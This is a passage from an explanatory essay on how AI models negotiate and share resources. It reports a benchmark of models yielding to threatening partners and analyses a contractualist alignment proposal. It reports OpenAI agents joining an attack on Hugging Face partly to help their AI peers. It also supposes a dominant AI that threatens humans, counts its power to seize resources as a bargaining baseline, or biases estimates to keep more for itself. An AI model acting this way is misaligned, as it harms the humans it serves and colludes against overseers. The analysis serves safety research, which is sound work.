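Wu and colleagues scored a model 1 for reaching the best total, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in. Nemotron therefore scored higher than Astra, but a fair-division theorist would rank Astra's agreement higher. The nine packages together were worth 36 points to each group. Astra's group got exactly half by its own valuation, so it had no reason to envy the other group's share. Nemotron's partner got less than half and would have preferred the model's packages, which it valued at 21 points.

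Giving in could also be a reasonable way to pursue the models' goal, since it guaranteed a total of 40. Holding out might bring 42 if the partner was bluffing, but only 10 if the threat was real, so it was the better choice only if Astra was at least 94% sure of a bluff. But an agent that always reasons this way will attract threats, because others will learn that threatening it works.

Most models often gave in to a partner like this. The table covers all the conflict tasks each model could solve alone. Holding firm includes cases where the two sides never agreed.

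| Model | Reached the best total | Held firm without reaching it | Gave in | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30% | 46% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28% | 4% | 68% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% | 35% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 6% | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 2% |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the weaker agreements, because the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic always found the best division when they worked alone and knew what both sides wanted. They reached it 84% of the time with a cooperative partner but only 14% of the time with the threatening one. The loss was usually small, and their agreements still averaged 95% of the best total.

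More reasoning made the models more likely to give in. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90% of runs at its normal setting and 96% with more effort. In another camping task, Gemini 4 Argon held out for 42 points in all three runs at its normal setting. With more effort, it gave in at once all three times and scored 37 and 40.

Some of these tasks came from recorded negotiations between people. Only one of the 13 human pairs had reached the best total, compared with 24% of runs by the leading models. But the people were bargaining for their own points, so they had no reason to aim for the best total. Wu and colleagues note that earlier negotiation benchmarks mostly measured what a model could perceive about others or win for itself.

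The benchmark doesn't show whether an AI would share fairly if it were stronger and wanted the goods for itself, because the models had instructions to care about both sides and their partner made the threats. The results matter more for humans who might ask an AI to negotiate for them. In the earlier example of a costly attack, a dominant AI gained from threatening humans who gave in more than about 55% of the time. A representative that gave in 81% of the time would make such a threat profitable, at least with those payoffs.

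An AI's willingness to accommodate its partners might also benefit other AIs at the expense of humans. Wu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents took part partly because of "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

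### Training an AI to reason about agreement

Developers could try to make an AI share fairly by training it to act on terms that everyone affected would accept. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose a version of this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). *Contractualism* is the view that people with different goals can work out how to act by asking what they would agree to under suitable conditions.

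Real negotiations are often too slow or expensive, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use approximations. An AI might simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. It would put in more effort only when that was likely to improve the answer enough to justify it. For example, a town might ban loud music after 10 p.m. because most residents would agree to that rule. If all the neighbours consented to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI that understood the rule's purpose could recommend an exception.

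The researchers tested the idea by prompting models with 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In one kind, the agent needs a protected file but can't reach the colleague who owns it. In half of the situations, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule was meant to protect. Models told to think in terms of rules often got these cases wrong. Those told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all the cases right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and length.

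Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what the parties would agree to, so their experiment shows that models can apply this method but doesn't test whether it leads to fair results. The models also didn't have to give up anything themselves. In Wu and colleagues' conflict tasks, models pushed back at least once in 86% of the runs in which they eventually gave in, so knowing the right answer may not be enough to make a model act on it.

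Training can make some commitments firmer. The leading models that gave in over camping supplies passed at least 93% of tests in which a teammate pressed them to do something unsafe. Wu and colleagues think this is because developers focus on safety in training. Developers might make models similarly firm about fair terms if they could say precisely what those terms were.

### Which disagreement point would a simulated negotiation use?

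In their formal model, Levine and colleagues define the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline". This is the Nash solution, so the result depends on the baseline the AI assumes.

For the late-night party, the baseline is easy to identify: the music stops at ten if the neighbours don't agree. For a dominant AI, the baseline could be that the AI seizes 90 units and leaves humans with nothing, in which case a simulated negotiation would give humans 5 units. If the baseline were separate lives, with 30 units for humans and 50 for the AI, humans would get 40. If neither side had a prior claim to anything, humans would get 50. An AI that sincerely followed the proposal could arrive at any of these figures.

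Elsewhere, the proposal requires that each party do better than its "best outside option" and that the agreement be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. The ban on coercion may rule out the first baseline, depending on what it covers. If it covers only conduct during the negotiation, an AI could make no threats and still compare each offer with what it could seize. If it also covers what a party may do after the talks fail, the proposal resembles Gauthier's proviso, which excludes gains that come from making others worse off. Developers would then have to decide whether taking unclaimed sunlight or ore makes humans worse off, and Gauthier and Torek disagree about that.

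The same gap could appear in a developer's written statement of values. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and developers then train it on the results. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. But a principle of seeking terms everyone could accept would not be enough to protect humans against a dominant AI, because what people could accept depends on what they would get without an agreement. A constitution would also need to rule out counting the AI's power to seize resources when judging which terms are acceptable.

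Levine and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no disagreement point. An AI could give fixed weights to everyone's welfare, with equal weights as a reasonable default, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Threats would then have no effect. However, as with the utilitarian rule, the division could depend entirely on how someone chose to compare human welfare with the AI's.

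The cost of computation brings a similar problem back into the Nash version. Levine and colleagues have the AI subtract each method's computational cost from the product of gains the method is expected to achieve. Suppose the AI could seize 90 of 100 units and had a simple rule that gave humans 7, for a product of 7 × 3 = 21. A simulated negotiation would find the Nash solution, which gives humans 5 units, for a product of 5 × 5 = 25. If the rule cost 1 and the simulation cost 8, the AI would use the rule, because 20 is more than 17. Doubling every number on the human utility scale would raise the products to 42 and 50, and the AI would run the simulation instead, because 42 is more than 41. Humans would then get 5 units instead of 7, although nobody's preferences had changed.

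In real negotiations, humans might benefit from hiding how badly they need the first few units. Accurate simulation could also remove this advantage. If seizure is the baseline, an AI that modelled those needs more accurately would give humans less.

When the AI is one of the parties, it would be judging its own case. It might misjudge what humans would accept, or favour estimates that let it keep more. Levine and colleagues propose having separate AIs argue for the different parties and a human committee accept or reject the result. Developers could then train the AI on the agreements the committee approved. This would be most useful before the AI became dominant, while developers could still retrain it if the committee rejected the result. Once the AI was dominant, the fairness of its terms would depend on what it had already learned and, as in Mohseni's model, on how much weight it gave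 to human interests against its own goals.
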